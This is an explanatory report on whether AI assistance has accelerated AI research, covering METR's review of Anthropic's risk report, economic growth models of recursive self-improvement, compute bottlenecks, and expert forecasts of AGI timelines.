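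METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

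Whether Cotra is right depends partly on how the two conditions are read. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly less than a doubling. The policy also uses the *fastest* sustained rate as its baseline, so if progress was slow just before late 2025, the speedup would look larger in METR's comparison than in the policy's. However, it is enough under the policy for Anthropic to expect a doubling, even if one hasn't happened yet. After a year of acceleration, that expectation is easier to defend than the claim that nothing has changed.

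### The timing of the share offering

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the results came out in the month of the planned offering. Investors like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. A company that chooses what outsiders may publish could also remove evidence that doesn't flatter it.

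METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though it depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit well with a plan to exaggerate. Its public statement in August gave a lower figure than its private report, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A cynic could answer that warnings about a powerful product are also good advertising. The offering is a good reason to want to see the redacted evidence, but it does little to show that METR overestimated the acceleration.

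### Tasks with clear answers

A more serious problem is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks a program can grade, and the hardest parts of research, such as choosing a question, can't be graded that way. Models could be improving twice as fast at gradable tasks without improving any faster at those parts of research. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

Naam finds that, in OpenAI's internal records, the length of task its models complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This shows that progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean equal progress in real research. Research may still have sped up, though, because a model that finishes only short tasks can save a researcher many hours a week.

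The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is hard to interpret because it could reflect larger training runs as well as better research. GPT-5.6 Sol made a clearer contribution to AI development when it launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that guesses a larger model's next tokens so that the larger one can check several at once. OpenAI reported that the improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This contribution is far smaller than a doubling of progress.

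Epoch AI estimates that, across the industry, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. A new training method is the most likely explanation, as it is for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. So outside Anthropic, there is not yet good public evidence that AI assistance has substantially changed the overall rate of AI progress.

### Has discovery sped up elsewhere?

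If AI can double the pace of research inside a company, we might expect faster progress in other fields where people use it heavily. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The results vary widely between fields.

Reports of software vulnerabilities have increased sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number rose from 9 to 36 in less than half a year. But many of the new finds are minor, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but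 only 10% more exploited ones.

Mathematics has probably sped up too, but it is harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, which reflects how easy papers have become to write as well as how much mathematicians have discovered. METR also counted solutions to famous open problems. Three from the lists it examined fell with the help of AI in 2026, but such solutions are so rare that METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration. (The large results of November came after the study.)

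The search for more efficient algorithms is the field most relevant to AI improving AI, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It examined seven long-running records, including the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model to a set loss. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change. AI's five contributions to the training-time record together account for a fairly small share of the progress. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, concluded that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead", given how little so much computation had produced.

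This is puzzling because these problems can be scored quickly and reliably, which is what self-improving systems need. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on optimising algorithms. In April, for instance, Anthropic announced that it was donating up to $100 million of model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Improving algorithms may also be harder for language models. People have competed for some of these records for years, so the easy improvements may be gone, whereas old software still contains many mistakes that nobody had looked for.

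Some of the progress could also be secret. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train a model has a strong incentive not to publish it, and METR thinks it quite plausible that companies are making such discoveries at an increasing rate. Outsiders may not be able to match this progress even with the same models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop leading language models, including work on pretraining and on the chips used for training.

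## Would AI that builds AI keep accelerating or slow down?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models may now be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the pace could rise further, hold steady or fall back. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Economists have a simple model of how these two effects combine, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which numbers to use in that model.

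### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. A doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to the level of GPT-2. The time this takes fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is nine to ten doublings in seven years.

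In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which technology improves faster when more people work on it, but each advance makes the next one harder. In one version, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^r / A

R is research effort, and dividing by A represents the easy ideas running out. The exponent r measures the returns to research. When progress is steady, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

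While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers and buy chips. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so R grows in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(r−1), and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take this long:

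| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | Same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 39 months | 182 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Other versions of Jones's model give different total times for the same r, but the threshold is still 1. For example, if twice the effort always brings twice the speed, ten doublings take 38 months at r = 1.2 and 321 months at r = 0.7.

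### Can thinking replace experiments?

The table leaves out the computation researchers need to test their ideas. Epoch AI warns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that this omission can make the case for an explosion look stronger than it is.

Suppose that thinking, L, and computation for experiments, E, matter equally:

R = √(L × E)

If E is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies research effort by only √2, or about 1.4. An r of 1.2 then has the same effect as an r of 0.6, and ten doublings take about 282 months (23.5 years). Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

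In reality, the supply of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the chips for thinking and for experiments both grew at that rate, the doubling time in the same model, with r still at 1.2, would fall to about 2.3 months and stay there. AI research would greatly amplify the effect of the growth in chips, but it could not keep accelerating without more of them.

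The square root also assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. An AI researcher might do this by designing smaller tests, predicting results or catching a bug before a run starts. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, research effort stops growing once the chips are busy. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, and ten doublings take 6,138 months, more than 500 years. A less extreme possibility is

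R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

Here, if L and E start out equal, even unlimited thinking can at most double research effort. But if thinking can replace experiments easily enough, a fixed supply of chips hardly matters in the long run, and the result approaches the 35 months in the table.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and computation can replace each other in AI research. They fitted two models to data from 2014 to 2024 on only four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour and computation replace each other easily in the baseline model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

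An AI company could learn more about this question by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computation, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and also included values below 1. They also point to serious problems with the data, since researchers have only imperfect measures of both the effort put into AI software and the resulting progress.

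Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, and that the number of researchers and the computation for experiments each roughly triple too. Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both on a logarithmic scale, this gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ a great deal. If effort triples each year, they imply the following values of r:

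| Estimated yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same efficiency gain as before would imply a lower r. Outsiders can't work out how fast effort is growing, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and agents.

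The simple model also assumes that AI already does all the research. AI now does only part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues use a test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress can accelerate without more chips or people only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

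Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly helping engineers. Staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and 16 increases of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the productivity of people, who are one part of research effort, so the true average increase per point was probably below 9%. However, they believe the effect of each point has been growing, so recent increases may be larger than the average.

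In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call this calibration "very loose". They list several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 15% test also leaves out money. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect can produce self-sustaining acceleration even where software research alone would not. This effect should work more slowly, since companies have to build data centres and chip factories.

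### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled and works backwards to how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra's argument goes as follows:

1. **AI has roughly doubled the pace.** This assumes that METR's estimate is right and that AI caused most of the acceleration.
2. **Software is improving two to three times as fast as before.** If the growth of training computation has not sped up, software has to account for the whole increase in effective compute. If software used to provide half the growth, it must now be improving three times as fast.
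3. **This takes four to nine times as much labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment computation matter equally, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress.
4. **The labour uplift is now about ten.** Faster progress uses up ideas faster, so researchers need more help each month just to keep up the new pace.
5. **Superintelligence could follow within a year.** This assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who then produce better models even sooner.

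A labour uplift of ten means that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though such self-reports have been wrong before.

The third step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour counts for 70% and computation for 30%, the uplift needed is about 2.7 to 4.8. With the weights reversed, it is 10 to 39. If labour and computation could hardly replace each other, no amount of labour would be enough. Cotra acknowledges that the uplift could be substantially more or less than ten.

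The last step is much more speculative, and Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. If the pace stays doubled, the next 12 months will bring as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every six months, they will bring about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, about 10.8. We can't tell from one measurement of a doubled pace which of these to expect. The extrapolation also assumes that faster progress on tasks a program can grade carries over to nearly all cognitive work.

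Cotra's figures don't pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. With equal weights, ten times as much labour multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. The index has risen at least 16 points since early 2025, so the gain is at most about 7.5% per point, half of what is needed for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. A further acceleration is still possible, because most of the uplift may have come recently and Anthropic keeps adding chips, but Cotra's figures don't show that it would sustain itself.

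Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the size of an explosion after AI has fully automated AI research. They thought it would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but gave only a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A reader commenting on the essay's LessWrong version worried that the formal model made these guesses look better founded than they were. Half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI labs.

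### Lambert's case for slower progress

Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that AI is improving AI but won't cause an explosion. An explosion would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to keep these conditions from being met, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

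Lambert's first reason is that agents can automate only a narrow part of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as the loss in Karpathy's autoresearch, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks, and says it never changed his job.

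Later evidence is mixed, since agents showed much this weakness in the shadow evaluation but did well in TasteVal, where they could measure success.

Lambert's second reason is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four agents, perhaps even 30 or 40, but few people could think of useful tasks for 300 every day. If people must do 10% of the work, even an unlimited number of agents can't speed it up more than tenfold. One reply is that the share people must do is shrinking, and at 1% the limit would be a hundredfold. AI managers could also hand out the tasks, but Lambert expects them to run into the same difficulty, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

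Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lambert considers this a small source of friction, but one that better models won't remove.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a steady gain in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. So even if Lambert is right that a graph of progress will be a straight line, models could still become far more capable.

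### Do agents run out of easy improvements?

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but more time doesn't help it reach the high ones. The comparison fits the results of a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

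A better model may find good ideas that this one can't. The test therefore shows that spending more on the same agent has limits, but not that AI research as a whole will stall. Progress would slow only if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the models improved, and r is supposed to measure whether it does.

AI could also cause a temporary burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", by making some parts of development much cheaper. A growth spurt would look exactly like the start of an explosion until the part that AI could not improve made up most of the cost.

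### Training runs and physical experiments take time

The growth model also leaves out the time it takes to build each new system. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, it implies infinitely many doublings in just over 46 months. Ord argues that this can't happen if it always takes some minimum time for an AI system to help build a better one and for that one to start work.

For example, suppose that each doubling requires a new model and that developers need at least three months to produce one. Ten doublings then take 38 months instead of 35, which is a small difference, but twenty take 68 months instead of 43. If each new model brought more than one doubling, growth could still speed up, but it would never become infinite.

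Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate until the loop runs at machine speed, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress at the old rate would still happen every year. He also shows that researchers can't confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period, because growth that looks explosive now may slow later, and growth that doesn't may become explosive. He recommends tracking how long each generation of models takes to build and how far developers can shorten that time.

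Changes to a harness take seconds or minutes to test, while a better pretraining method can take months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. An acceleration in software would therefore spread slowly to hardware, medicine and other fields that depend on physical experiments. AI might need fewer experiments if it chose them better, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Developers could probably create a system that outdoes AI researchers without such trials. Superintelligence in every field would be harder to reach without them, because some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet.

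### Will a shortage of chips slow research?

AI companies use most of their research computation for experiments and for training other than the final training of their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training took only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. AI that thinks faster would speed up research less if the experiments had to wait for chips.

Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If this holds generally, better algorithms will bring little benefit once companies can't afford larger training runs. The opposing argument is that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Nobody has tested how well this would work at a leading AI company.

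Chips may become scarce for political reasons too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of data could also slow progress, because some of the gains credited to better algorithms come from better training data. Filtering the pretraining text may be a one-time improvement, but AI could help build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

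The main reply to all these arguments is that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Forecasts

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. Jack Clark's 60% forecast, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, is about AI that could build its own successor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when companies would do better with AI researchers than with human ones. Some of them helped write AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

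The news site Digg reported a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Demis Hassabis, whose forecast appeared in The Free Press Journal, has a more demanding idea of AGI. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay is about learning on the job, and METR's *Notes* include Thomas Kwa's forecast of when AI will do nearly all AI research.

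| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI learns on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work | 50% by 2032 |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI could autonomously build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
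| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Only the second forecast by Lifland and colleagues is for something close to superintelligence as people usually define it. They assume in both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development much. The older forecasts in the table may not reflect what Patel and Kwa think now.

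METR's findings at Anthropic changed Lifland and colleagues' views more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI researchers would surpass human ones in this sense before 2029. Even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is what they think METR's report implies. The model may well have been too cautious, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement.

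Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most pointed to 2027 for the first of their two events. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, while extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The agreement counts for less because so much of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, also uses Anthropic's data. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

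Forecasters surveyed before these results were much more cautious. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 8%. When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed. So even if AI became that capable, most of the experts and superforecasters didn't expect such an acceleration by 2029.

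Lambert expects several years of "lossy" improvement, though he thinks AI could still become able to do most remote work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, predicting that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and where it is unclear how much users have gained. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Narayanan's prediction will soon prove wrong for AI research, because companies would no longer need people even for the work between tasks.
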